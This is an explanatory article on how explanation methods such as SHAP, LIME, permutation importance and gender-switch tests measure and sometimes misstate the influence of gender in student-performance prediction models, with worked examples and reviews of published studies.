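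Men were much more likely than women to get low grades (28.3 percent versus 10.3 percent). They made up 73 percent of the students with low grades and 44 percent of the others. A model that used only each student's gender would therefore have an AUC of about 0.65, which is high for a single binary input.

Yanagiura and colleagues calculated SHAP values for a boosted-tree model that also used scores from a test of general skills, such as planning and teamwork. High-school grades ranked first, the English test second and gender third, followed by the Japanese and maths tests. Being male raised the predicted risk. The researchers warn that this probably reflects social and structural differences between men and women rather than a direct effect of gender.

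Gender thus still ranked fairly high even with high-school grades and three tests in the model. Male and female students may have differed in something that only shows after entry, such as attendance or study habits, which a model built at the start of term has no data on.

The researchers also asked whether such an early model works equally well for different students. They defined an at-risk group of 315 students who had at least two of four characteristics: being male, studying in the department with the worst grades, entering through sporting or cultural achievements, and coming from a low-ranking high school. Of this group, 41.6 percent got low grades, compared with 15.9 percent of the other students. Without the skills test, the AUCs were:

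| Method | At-risk group | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Boosted trees | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random forest (an average of many separate trees) | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The random forest predicted the size of the risk poorly, so the researchers trusted the other two methods more, which were less accurate for the at-risk group. Both also underestimated the risk for some students in that group. These students had a low predicted risk because of their good grades and test scores, but they did badly more often than predicted. An early warning system could easily miss them. Adding the skills test improved the predictions slightly for both groups but didn't remove the problem.

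Being male was only one of the criteria, so this is not a comparison of men with women. Grouping students by their risk factors also makes them more alike in those factors, so a model has less information for ranking students within the group. This could explain part of the lower AUC.

### Colombia: gender came last

De La Hoz, Garcia-Yerena and Torres-Rojas (2026), in *Actionable Learning Analytics*, found the opposite in a far larger dataset of 921,041 records of Colombian students who took a national exam at the end of school and another near the end of university. They predicted whether a student would reach one of the top two of four levels in the university exam. The 13 inputs were five scores from the school exam and eight facts about the student's background, including gender.

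The best model, which used boosted trees, had an average AUC of 0.85 in cross-validation and an AUC of 0.91 on students left out of the training data. Gender ranked last, with an average SHAP value of 0.017, compared with 0.182 for school maths. The five exam scores together accounted for about two thirds of the total attribution, and gender accounted for less than 2 percent.

The exam scores may mediate some of gender's influence and so hide it. Men averaged higher than women in all five school subjects, with the largest gap in maths (56.0 to 51.8). De La Hoz and colleagues therefore recommend using gender to check how the model treats different groups, rather than dismissing it as irrelevant.

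The gender gap in outcomes was also smaller than in Japan. Men averaged 103 in the university exam and women 100, whereas Japanese men were almost three times as likely as women to get low grades. Both models used earlier results as inputs, so the size of the outcome gap may explain much of the difference in gender's rank. These two studies aren't enough to tell, because they also differ in country, the quality of the earlier results, and whether the outcome is a grade from teachers or a score in a national exam.

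### A popular dataset of invented students

Many people learn to build student models with "Students Performance in Exams", a file from the data-sharing website Kaggle. The students in it are almost certainly invented. A portfolio project called *student success exams* analyses what its author describes as fictional data, made with a generator that Royce Kimmons hosts for data science students. It quotes the generator's description, which says the data contain three exam scores and various personal, social and economic factors "that have interaction effects upon them". *Students Performance in Exams*, a tutorial on the data science learning site Jovian, uses the same sentence to describe the Kaggle file. The match is indirect evidence, but it would be hard to explain if the students were real.

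*StudentsPerformance* (2024), on OpenML, another data-sharing site, appears to be a copy of the same file. It has 1,000 rows, with columns for gender, ethnicity, parents' education, type of lunch, a test preparation course, and marks in maths, reading and writing. OpenML describes the marks as ones that students achieved and doesn't mention a generator, so users could easily miss the data's origin.

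When a program generates the student data, its author decides how strongly gender predicts marks. If gender ranks high in a model trained on that data, the model has recovered a rule in the program, and high accuracy only means that it recovered the rules well. Such a study can show that software works or teach someone how to calculate SHAP values, but it isn't evidence about real girls and boys and shouldn't be counted among the cases in which gender ranked high.

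The gender coefficient is also likely to be misleading in a model that predicts maths marks from the other columns in the file, because those columns include reading and writing marks. If the generator gives girls better marks in reading and writing and boys better marks in maths, gender will look more important than the raw maths gap suggests.

### Small samples and divided inputs

Real data can also mislead when a gender gap arises by chance, as among the four women on the engineering course. If a class has 20 girls and 20 boys, each with a 25 percent risk of failing, the girls' and boys' failure rates will differ by 15 percentage points or more about a third of the time. With 1,000 of each, the typical chance gap is only about 2 points. The 18-point gap at the Japanese university is far too large to have arisen by chance.

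A small sample makes the rank of every input unreliable. If a model has a dozen weak inputs, any of them, including gender, could come first by chance. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis on different random samples of the same students. If gender ranks first in one sample and eighth in the next, its rank means very little.

Gender can also rank higher because of how researchers arrange the other inputs. It usually fills a single column, but a model may have a separate column for every region, as the Spanish one does, and each of these gets only part of the attribution for region as a whole. Yanagiura and colleagues instead combined the 33 scores from their skills test into three before calculating the SHAP values, and one of the three, the ability to plan and carry out tasks, came fifth. Its component scores would probably have ranked lower separately. To compare gender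 fairly with an input like region, a researcher can add up each student's SHAP values for all the region columns before averaging across students.

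## How do SHAP and LIME show what gender contributes?

The rankings of gender in the Japanese and Colombian models came from SHAP values. SHAP takes the difference between a student's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for similar students. In their general form, both tools change the inputs and record how the prediction changes, so researchers can use them on almost any model that predicts student performance.

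### The Shapley formula

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. The inputs take the place of the players, and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, write the share of input j as:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

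Here n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that doesn't include j. The Σ means adding up the results for every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when j is added.

The first bracket is a weight, in which |S| is the number of inputs in S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 (and 0! is 1). The n inputs can be added in n! orders, and the weight is the share of those orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

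Most models can't run with an input missing. The usual solution is to fill the gap with values from other students and average the predictions. Take a boy with an earlier failure from the hypothetical year group of 100 pupils:

- With neither input, his prediction is the average for all the pupils, 0.29.
- With gender only, it is 0.35. The software keeps "boy" and borrows the earlier-failure record of each of the 100 pupils in turn. The model returns 0.20 for the 70 records without a failure and 0.70 for the 30 with one.
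- With earlier failure only, it is 0.60, the average of 0.70 for a boy and 0.50 for a girl.
- With both inputs, it is 0.70.

Two inputs can arrive in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half:

| Order | Added by gender | Added by earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gender first | 0.35 − 0.29 = 0.06 | 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 |
| Earlier failure first | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.29 = 0.31 |
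| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.41, the difference between his risk of 0.70 and the average of 0.29. SHAP values always add up in this way.

Some versions of SHAP fill in the missing values only from similar pupils. When gender is the only known feature, they would average over the boys and get 0.40 instead of 0.35, and the boy's SHAP value for gender would be about 0.09.

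Interpreting a SHAP value also requires knowing its scale and what its sign means. In this example, 0.08 means 8 percentage points of risk. Software for boosted trees often reports SHAP values in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses before it converts the sum to a probability. On that scale, 0.08 changes the risk by at most 2 percentage points. The meaning of the sign depends on which outcome the researchers coded as 1. Lu and colleagues coded a pass as 1, so a positive SHAP value in their model means a lower risk of failing.

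The full calculation quickly becomes impractical, because 30 inputs form more than a billion sets. Cohausz describes a common shortcut, KernelSHAP, in *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*. It fits a linear formula to the predictions for a sample of sets, and uses the formula's coefficients as the estimated SHAP values. Sets with almost all or almost none of the inputs get the most weight, because they show most clearly what a single input adds.

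### From one pupil to a ranking

Repeating the calculation for the other pupils gives:

| | Pupils | Predicted risk | SHAP value of gender | SHAP value of earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls without an earlier failure | 40 | 0.10 | −0.060 | −0.130 |
| Girls with an earlier failure | 10 | 0.50 | −0.085 | +0.295 |
| Boys without an earlier failure | 30 | 0.20 | +0.055 | −0.145 |
| Boys with an earlier failure | 20 | 0.70 | +0.080 | +0.330 |

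The SHAP values for gender would average to zero, because the boys' positive values cancel the girls' negative ones. Researchers therefore drop the signs before averaging. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.065 for gender and 0.191 for earlier failure, so earlier failure ranks first.

Signed SHAP values can be used to divide the gap between boys' and girls' average predicted risk among the features. The gap is 0.22. Gender accounts for 0.13 of it, adding 0.065 to the average boy's risk and subtracting 0.065 from the average girl's. The remaining 0.09 is attributed to earlier failure, which is more common among boys. The SHAP value of gender therefore leaves out most of the influence that runs through a mediator such as earlier failure.

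A beeswarm plot shows all the students' SHAP values. Each input has a row, each student is a dot in every row, and the dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value. The dot's colour shows the student's value for that input, usually from blue for low to red for high. Gender has only two values in most datasets, so its row has two colours. Which gender is red depends on which one the researchers coded as 1.

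If boys are shown in red and girls in blue, the gender row for the 100 pupils has two clumps of red dots to the right of zero and two clumps of blue dots to the left. The distance between the colours shows how much gender affects the prediction. The spread within each colour shows that the effect of gender also depends on other features, in this case whether the pupil has failed before. In some models, both colours appear on both sides of zero, which means that being a boy raises the predicted risk for some boys and lowers it for others.

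Gender can also be split into several columns, like region in the Spanish model. Suppose a boy's SHAP values are +0.05 for the "male" column and +0.03 for the "female" column, which is 0 for him. Gender raised his risk by 0.08, but a ranking by column would show two weaker inputs. To rank gender as one input, the researcher has to add each student's two values before taking the absolute value, because they may have opposite signs. If the boy's values were +0.05 and −0.03, gender would have raised his risk by only 0.02, but adding the absolute values would give 0.08.

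### LIME step by step

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes how LIME explains the prediction for one student by inventing similar students. For the same boy with an earlier failure, it works like this:

1. LIME creates artificial pupils by changing some of the boy's inputs. With two yes-or-no inputs there are only four kinds of pupil, and for simplicity LIME creates equally many of each.
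2. It runs the student model on all of them. The predictions are 0.70 for a boy with an earlier failure, 0.50 for a girl with one, 0.20 for a boy without one and 0.10 for a girl without one.
3. It gives more weight to artificial pupils who are closer to the real one. Suppose that each change halves the weight. Exact copies of the boy then count fully, pupils with one change count half, and girls without an earlier failure count a quarter.
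4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted predictions.

The result is:

predicted risk ≈ 0.06 + 0.17 if the pupil is a boy + 0.47 if the pupil has an earlier failure

The gender coefficient of 0.17 lies between the model's two gender differences, 0.20 among pupils with an earlier failure and 0.10 among the others. It is closer to 0.20 because the boy has an earlier failure. The formula gives him a risk of 0.69, so it matches the model well near him. For a girl without an earlier failure, it gives 0.06 instead of the model's 0.10.

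For the same boy and model, LIME gives a value of 0.17, about twice the SHAP value of 0.08. The values differ because LIME compares him with a girl, while SHAP compares him with the average across all pupils, half of whom are boys.

In general, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the student model f for artificial students near student x, and πₓ stands for the weights. Ω penalizes complexity to keep the explanation short. As Cohausz explains, the user also chooses how many inputs LIME should list. If the limit is ten and gender comes eleventh, LIME won't list gender, even though it had some effect.

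Researchers who compare SHAP and LIME sometimes put the results on a common scale. *A Human-Centric Approach* took the absolute values of both and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. This makes the rankings comparable, but a reader can no longer tell whether gender raised or lowered a student's predicted result.

### Permutation importance, tree gain and partial dependence

Other tools describe the model as a whole. Permutation importance, for example, measures how much worse the predictions become when the researcher shuffles one input. To test gender, the researcher randomly reassigns the recorded genders among the students and runs the model again without retraining it. In the 100-pupil example, shuffling gender lowers the AUC from 0.79 to about 0.75, so its permutation importance is about 0.04. Shuffling earlier failure lowers the AUC to about 0.58, so its permutation importance is about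 0.21.

Gender's importance depends on how the researcher measures performance. At a threshold of 0.30, gender doesn't affect which students this model flags, so its importance for accuracy is zero.

Tree gain is a by-product of training. Each yes-or-no question in a decision tree reduces the model's error on the training data, and the software adds up these reductions for each input. A single tree for the 100 pupils would split on earlier failure first, because that reduces the error most, and then on gender, which would get about 8 percent of the total reduction in squared error. If the tree split on gender first, gender would get 22 percent, although the predictions would be identical.

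Partial dependence is the average prediction when every pupil has the same value for one input. For gender, the researcher records all 100 pupils as boys, runs the model and averages the predictions, then does the same with all of them recorded as girls. The average is 0.35 for boys and 0.22 for girls. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the actual gap of 0.22 because each pupil keeps their own record of earlier failure in both runs. For a numerical input such as absences, the researcher repeats this for many values and plots a curve.

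### Switching a student's recorded gender

The most direct test is to change one student's recorded gender, leave everything else alone and run the model again. For the boy, this lowers the predicted risk from 0.70 to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.60, the model flags him only if he is recorded as a boy.

A school can run this test on everyone and count the flags that change:

| Threshold | Flags that change if the school switches each pupil's gender | Flags that change if it retrains the model without gender |
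|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.15, switching the pupils' recorded gender removes the flags from the 30 boys with no earlier failure and adds flags to the 40 girls with no earlier failure. A model retrained without gender gives all 70 pupils the same risk, which is below the threshold, so the boys lose their flags and the girls remain unflagged. The switch test shows how many flags depend on gender in the current model, but a school would have to retrain the model to find out what would happen without gender.

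Cohausz extended the switch test to all kinds of inputs. For a student predicted to drop out, the procedure changes the inputs that LIME lists as raising the risk, one at a time. A yes-or-no input takes its other value, a category takes each possible value in turn, and a number moves one standard deviation towards the average. If no single change alters the prediction, the procedure changes pairs of inputs, then larger groups.

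Cohausz applied this to 1,738 registrations for a first-year computer science course at the University of Mannheim, where 18 percent of the records were for women. In the test data, the model predicted that 26 students would drop out, and for 14 of them a single change altered the prediction. Most of these changes involved other courses or the choice of exam date, but age also appeared several times. Gender was available to the model but wasn't among the inputs that LIME listed most often.

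Switching the recorded gender doesn't show what would have happened if the boy had been born a girl, because he might then have had no earlier failures. *Counterfactual fairness* is a stricter standard that takes this into account. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) explains that a model meets this standard if a person's prediction stays the same when their group is changed and the effects of that change are traced through a causal model of the real world.

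Among the 100 pupils, 40 percent of boys and 20 percent of girls have an earlier failure. Suppose that gender causes this whole difference and that being a girl never causes a failure. If the boy had been a girl, he would then have had a 50 percent chance of avoiding his earlier failure, and his average risk would be 0.30 instead of the 0.50 the switch test gives.

The answer therefore depends on the causal diagram. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) tested models that predict law students' first-year grades. Changing students' race in the causal model changed the predictions, but changing their sex hardly did. In that causal model, being male or female had almost the same influence on earlier grades and admission test scores, so changing a student's sex barely changed them.

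All the results for the 100 pupils describe the same model:

| Tool | Question it answers | Result for gender |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | How far does gender move this boy's risk from the average? | +0.08 |
| LIME | Among pupils like him, how much higher is the predicted risk for boys? | +0.17 |
| Gender switch | What would the model predict if his record said "girl"? | 0.50 instead of 0.70 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | How far does gender typically move a prediction? | 0.065 |
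| Permutation importance | How much worse does the model rank pupils if gender is scrambled? | AUC falls by 0.04 |
| Tree gain | How much did splits on gender reduce the error in training? | 8 percent of the total |
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction differ if all pupils are boys or all are girls? | 0.35 and 0.22 |

### Several tools on the same model

*Towards Transparent and Interpretable Predictions of Student Performance Using Explainable AI* (Kwakye, 2024) applies SHAP, LIME and partial dependence to models that predict grades in GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The data came from 766 pupils at one school in Essex. The best model used boosted trees and predicted the right grade, from 1 to 9, for 95 percent of test cases in English language and 91 percent in maths.

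This accuracy is probably inflated. Kwakye used SMOTE, which creates artificial pupils by blending data from real ones, to even out the number of pupils at each grade. The test set for English had 621 cases, far more than a researcher would normally hold back from 766 pupils. These cases were also spread fairly evenly over the nine grades, although few of the real pupils had low grades. The test data therefore seem to include artificial pupils who closely resemble those in the training data. SHAP can still show what this model does, but the model may have learned patterns that wouldn't hold for new pupils.

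In maths, SHAP showed that sex was one of the strongest inputs. Being male often raised the predicted grade and being female often lowered it, so the model tended to predict a higher risk of a poor grade for girls. Kwakye notes that boys do slightly better at the top maths grades nationally, and that the effect may come from biased assessment or social factors rather than ability.

In English, the explanations list "Sex" and "Gender" as two separate inputs. Kwakye suggests that the effect of "Gender" may reflect social and cultural identity. A simpler explanation is that the two columns in the school's data held nearly the same information and the model happened to use both. If so, each pupil's SHAP values for the two columns should be added together before anyone interprets them.

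LIME's explanation of one pupil's English grade, by contrast, mainly listed scores on reasoning tests and earlier attainment. It also listed age, but Kwakye knew that this column held the year the pupil joined the school. Someone who didn't know this could have concluded that older pupils do better or worse in English.

When Kwakye compared LIME with SHAP directly, LIME gave every input a value of zero. The possible reasons Kwakye gives include testing only one pupil and LIME not varying two-valued inputs, such as sex, enough. The model clearly responds to its inputs, so the comparison failed and the zeros aren't evidence that sex didn't matter.

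Lu and colleagues made a more careful comparison, although their model did not use gender. They studied 244 students on a computer science course in Wisconsin and used up to 42 assessment scores to predict who would get less than a C. After 24 assessments, the model flagged 20 of the 67 students in the test semester, including 19 of the 24 who went on to get less than a C.

The researchers explained the model with a version of SHAP for neural networks and with DiCE, a program that looks for small changes to a student's scores that would alter the prediction. DiCE treats a score as important if many of these sets of changes include it. Both methods ranked five early homework assignments near the top. But for individual students with all 42 scores, almost no assessment had the same rank under both methods, and the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.2.

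If gender ranks third by SHAP values, it may rank first or tenth by another method. Lu and colleagues recommend that teachers start with the assessments that both methods list for a student, but warn that agreement between the methods doesn't prove that an assessment affects the final result. Likewise, if both methods list gender, that doesn't prove that gender affects the result.

### What a teacher should conclude

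Suppose a tutor opens the explanation for one of the boys with an earlier failure and sees a risk of 0.70, with +0.33 for the earlier failure and +0.08 for being male. The gender figure means that, in the past data, boys failed more often than girls with the same record. The tutor learns nothing about this particular boy from it and can't do anything about his gender.

The tutor may be able to address whatever explains the figure. Gender often stands in for things the school didn't record, such as whether students hand in their homework. If boys at the school tend to hand in less homework, the tutor can check whether this boy does too. If he hands in all of it, the model may be overestimating his risk.

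A tutor who sees that gender lowers a girl's predicted risk may wrongly conclude that she doesn't need help. For example, a girl with an earlier failure has a gender value of −0.085 and a predicted risk of 0.50, so she gets no flag at a threshold of 0.60, even though half of the girls in her position fail.

If gender keeps appearing in explanations, the tutor should tell whoever is responsible for the system. That person can run the switch test on the whole year group to find out how many flags depend on gender, which a tutor can't see from one pupil's explanation.

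Deciding what to tell the pupils is harder. Cohausz argues that advice to students should mention only things they can change, and that the university should look into why a characteristic such as age matters and offer suitable help. Pupils in Kwakye's interviews had similar concerns. One said, "It felt like the prediction was based on things I can't change", and gave as examples where they came from and not having English as a first language.

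But if the school hides gender from the explanation while the model still uses it, the remaining values no longer add up to the prediction. The boy also can't find out that a girl with the same record wouldn't have been flagged. A school could avoid this by keeping gender out of its advice to him but telling all pupils that the model uses it.

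## When does an explanation misstate the influence of gender?

If a school leaves gender out of its model, the model may still predict higher risks for boys than for girls, even though a SHAP chart shows no contribution from gender. Gender can also get a clear attribution in a model whose average predictions for men and women are equal. The attributions may change when the school retrains the model on the same data or switches to another explanation method.

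### A model without gender

In the year group of 100 pupils, the model without gender predicts a risk of 0.633 for pupils with an earlier failure and 0.143 for the others. These predictions average 0.34 for boys and 0.24 for girls.

Population-averaged SHAP, which fills in missing inputs with values from all the pupils, gives gender a value of zero for every pupil, because knowing a pupil's gender never changes the output of a model that has no gender input. It therefore attributes the whole gap of about 0.10 to earlier failure.

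Conditional SHAP fills in missing inputs only from pupils who share the known ones. Take a boy with an earlier failure. The average prediction for all 100 pupils is 0.290, and for the 50 boys it is 0.339:

| Order | Added by gender | Added by earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gender first | 0.339 − 0.290 = 0.049 | 0.633 − 0.339 = 0.294 |
| Earlier failure first | 0.633 − 0.633 = 0 | 0.633 − 0.290 = 0.343 |
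| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.025 | 0.319 |

Conditional SHAP assigns 0.025 to gender for every boy and −0.025 for every girl, even though gender isn't an input to the model. It therefore attributes half of the gap between boys and girls to gender and half to earlier failure.

### Why researchers disagree about the two versions

Both calculations are correct. Population-averaged SHAP measures how the model's output responds to the gender column, while conditional SHAP measures how much knowing a pupil's gender helps someone guess the model's prediction.

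The main argument for population averaging is that a variable can't influence a model that doesn't include it. If an explanation gave gender a value of 0.025, a school might look for a gender column to remove and find none.

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it creates unrealistic pupils. If the inputs include the name of the school, the software will combine "boy" with the records of pupils at a girls' school. The training data contain no such pupils, so the model's prediction for them could be almost anything. Conditional SHAP avoids these combinations, but it has to estimate which values occur together, and that is hard when few pupils share a characteristic.

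Researchers use the name "SHAP" for different versions of the method. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, defines SHAP in its conditional form, but much of the software uses population averages. Population averaging is better for finding out how a model uses its gender column. A school can find out whether boys and girls get different predictions without SHAP, by comparing the predictions.

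### Why a zero doesn't establish equal treatment

If gender isn't an input to the model, its Shapley value is zero. In that case v(S ∪ {gender}) = v(S) for every set S of other inputs, so every term in the Shapley formula's sum is zero. This is true however much the predictions differ between boys and girls.

Suppose that all the boys play football, all the girls play netball, and sport is the model's only input. The model predicts a risk of 0.40 for every boy and 0.18 for every girl, as if it used gender. The population-averaged value of gender is still zero for every pupil, so a value of zero doesn't show that a model treats boys and girls equally.

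An explanation can also give gender a nonzero value when the model's average predictions for men and women are equal. In the music course, where the first test was biased against women, the model that uses gender gives men and women the same average risk of failing, 0.50. Its population-averaged values for gender still average +0.02 for men and −0.02 for women, because the model uses gender to correct for the biased test.

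*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes looking at a model's explanations as a whole. Under its definition, a model treats groups equally only if its logic doesn't depend on group membership, either directly or through other inputs. To test this, an auditor trains a second model to predict people's gender from the SHAP values for the first model's predictions about them. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats men and women differently.

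In the model without gender, only earlier failure has nonzero SHAP values for the 100 pupils. Guessing "boy" for pupils with an earlier failure and "girl" for the others is right for 20 boys and 40 girls, or 60 percent of pupils, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The test can also reveal differences that cancel out in the average prediction, such as when a model favours women on one input and penalizes them on another.

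This standard is very strict, since the model would fail the test even if a school considered earlier failure a legitimate reason to expect difficulties. Popoola and Sheppard use a more lenient condition, under which explanations should not differ between groups when people have the same task-relevant characteristics, but somebody has to decide which characteristics are relevant. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that explanations produced after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because certification depends on causal assumptions that the data can't confirm. A model's owner can also manipulate an explanation to hide the model's use of a protected attribute.

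### When retraining changes the ranking

Kwakye's data from a school in Essex had two columns, "Sex" and "Gender", that probably held nearly the same information. A model can rely on either of two interchangeable inputs, and small random choices during training determine which it uses more.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this makes a perfect ranking impossible. They consider three properties:

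- A *faithful* ranking matches the attributions in the model it describes.
- A *stable* ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- A *complete* ranking puts one of any two inputs ahead of the other, with no ties.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on "Sex", and another produces an equally good model that relies more on "Gender". A complete ranking has to put one column first, say "Sex". If the ranking is stable, it also puts "Sex" first for the model that relies more on "Gender", so it isn't faithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful.

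The proof is short because it assumes that equally good models differ in which of two correlated inputs they use more. In boosted trees, this happens because the first tree picks one input and uses up much of the information the two share, leaving less for the other to add later. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the models used the favoured input 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as trees are added.

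Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). They compared pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets, or 68 percent, at least one such pair had an unstable order, meaning that the less common order appeared in more than 10 percent of the models. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

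A dataset counts toward the 68 percent if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure does not mean that 68 percent of rankings are useless. Caraker and colleagues consider it an underestimate, because testing 20 models often fails to detect a borderline pair. But in a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs, some fairly stable ones will also cross the 10 percent line by chance. The datasets came from general machine-learning collections, and many student models have few inputs, such as the Colombian model with 13.

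### Are gender and earlier grades interchangeable?

The order in which an explanation ranks two inputs is close to random only if the inputs are highly correlated with each other and about equally important. In a medical dataset, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance switched places 48 percent of the time. Two others, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, switched only 2 percent of the time.

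Simulations by Caraker and colleagues show that even a small difference in importance can make the order of two correlated inputs more stable. At a correlation of 0.7, inputs with equal effects changed order about half the time. The figure fell to 19 percent when their effects differed by about a tenth, and to zero when they differed by a fifth. The results for a correlation of 0.9 are less clear. When the effects differed by a fifth, the order changed 48 percent of the time in one simulation and never in another.

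Gender and earlier grades usually fall far short of these conditions. With equal numbers of boys and girls, the correlation between gender and a grade is half the gender gap in standard deviations. Even the Finnish gap in reading and literature grades, 0.78 standard deviations, gives a correlation of only about 0.4. Among the 100 pupils, the correlation between being a boy and having an earlier failure is 0.22, and earlier failure has about three times gender's mean absolute SHAP value, so retraining should rarely reverse their ranking.

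Gender may still be interchangeable with a close proxy, such as sport in a school where nearly all the footballers are boys. It can also swap ranks with another weak input, such as age, because both attributions are small and vary between training runs. Earlier grades often correlate strongly with one another, so a retrained model may rely more on the maths grade and less on the science grade. Gender could then rank above science even though gender's attribution hasn't changed.

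The problem can be worse for ethnicity and income. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a postcode, which may reveal ethnicity and often correlates with income. If postcode and income are about equally useful to the model, two auditors who each train a copy of it may disagree about which matters more. Auditors who examine the same finished model don't have this problem.

Kuzilek and Cavuş (2024), in *Rashomon effect in Educational Research*, looked for unstable rankings in the Open University data. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that predict about equally well.) For each of four courses, they trained 424 tree-based models to predict students' results from six demographic features, including gender. Between 232 and 384 models per course predicted passes and failures nearly as accurately as the best one.

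These models could rank the same features differently. Neighbourhood deprivation and highest earlier qualification were the key features overall, but their importance varied between courses. The rankings were more consistent when the models only separated passes from failures than when they also predicted distinctions. Kuzilek and Cavuş therefore warn against generalizing from a single model's ranking, as most studies of student data do.

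### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness and allowing ties as a remedy. They train 25 or more models with different random seeds, average each input's attribution over them, and report a tie if two averages are too close to separate. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced changes of order among the correlated inputs from 18.7 to 3.7 percent.

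Suppose that gender has an average attribution of 0.030 and age 0.025, and that the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.010 across models. The number of models needed to keep the risk of getting the order wrong to 5 percent is:

number of models = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference ÷ average difference)²

Here the formula gives 2.71 × (0.010 ÷ 0.005)², or about 11 models. If the average difference were only 0.001, the school would need 271 models and would do better to report a tie. In practice, even 25 models can be too few. The two tumour measurements still changed order 30 percent of the time with 25, and the formula suggests that about 120 would be needed.

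Averaging better shows whether gender usually matters in models trained on this data. But the school flags pupils with one model, and a pupil who asks why they were flagged needs an explanation of that model. Explanations for individuals can vary a lot between models. In a simulation of loan applications, the main reason given to 43 percent of 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

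### When explanation methods disagree

Rankings can also differ when the model stays the same. In 2022, Swamy and colleagues used five explanation methods, including LIME, two versions of SHAP and DiCE, on neural networks that predicted students' success in five online courses. The methods differed on which inputs mattered, and the choice of method affected the results more than the choice of course did. The inputs described students' clicks and other study behaviour, so the study doesn't show how much the methods would differ on gender.

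Lu and colleagues found the same problem in more recent work when they compared SHAP with DiCE. Some methods are also more sensitive to retraining than others. In the medical data, Caraker and colleagues found that the order of importance was unstable for 41 percent of all input pairs with SHAP and 91 percent with permutation importance.

Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP measure different things, so some disagreement between them is harmless. A difference in how they rank gender is more worrying if the researcher wants to claim that gender is one of the main predictors. A school can check gender's influence with the switch test, which doesn't rely on any explanation method.

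### PISA 2022: low importance, unequal predictions

Trejo-Macotela, González-Peralta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Academic Resilience, and Gender Equity in Education Systems*, give an example of how little an importance ranking can reveal about differences between groups. They used PISA 2022 records of 613,744 students in 80 education systems to predict which students were academically resilient, meaning that they came from the most disadvantaged quarter in their country but scored in the top quarter in maths. Only 2.7 percent of the students met both conditions.

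The model with the highest AUC, 0.94, used boosted trees and six inputs. On a scale where the importances add up to 100, immigration status scored 38.1, social and economic status 31.1, repeating a year 14.0, science 11.0, reading 5.1 and gender 0.7. Yet the model picked boys as resilient 1.4 times as often as girls:

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| All students: share picked as resilient | 15.5% | 11.0% |
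| Resilient students: share picked | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| Other students: share wrongly picked | 13.8% | 8.9% |

Being picked is the good result here, so to compare the model with an early warning system, one can treat every student it didn't pick as flagged. The flag rate is then 84.5 percent for boys and 89.0 percent for girls. The false positive rate (the share of resilient students who are flagged) is 15.0 percent for boys and 20.3 percent for girls. But this flag doesn't mean "at risk", because the flagged students include wealthy students with excellent results.

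A model can produce such a gap while hardly using gender if the other inputs differ between boys and girls. But the direction of the gap is odd, because the model picked boys more often although fewer of them were resilient. The published rates imply that about 2.3 percent of the boys and 3.0 percent of the girls in the test data were resilient. Girls also tend to have better reading scores, so a model that largely ignores gender should pick more girls. One possible explanation is that the gender labels were swapped. The model would then still treat the two groups differently, but it would pick girls more often.

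The low importance of gender is also uncertain. Because so few students were resilient, Trejo-Macotela and colleagues used SMOTE to add artificial resilient students by blending real ones. Immigration status is coded as 1, 2 or 3, but blending could produce a value such as 1.4. If the researchers left such values in the training data, the model could use them to identify the artificial students. Immigration status would then look more important than it is, and the other inputs, including gender, would look less important.

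### Checks for each error

Most of these checks need the model and the student records as well as the explanation.

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| Gender gets a value of zero, but boys and girls get different predictions | Compare average risks and flag rates by gender, and try to guess gender from the SHAP values of the other inputs |
| Gender gets credit in a model that doesn't use it | Look at the list of inputs and find out whether the software uses conditional SHAP |
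| Two columns share the influence of gender | Add their SHAP values for each student, and switch both columns together in the switch test |
| Gender's rank depends on one training run | Retrain with different random seeds, average the attributions and allow ties |
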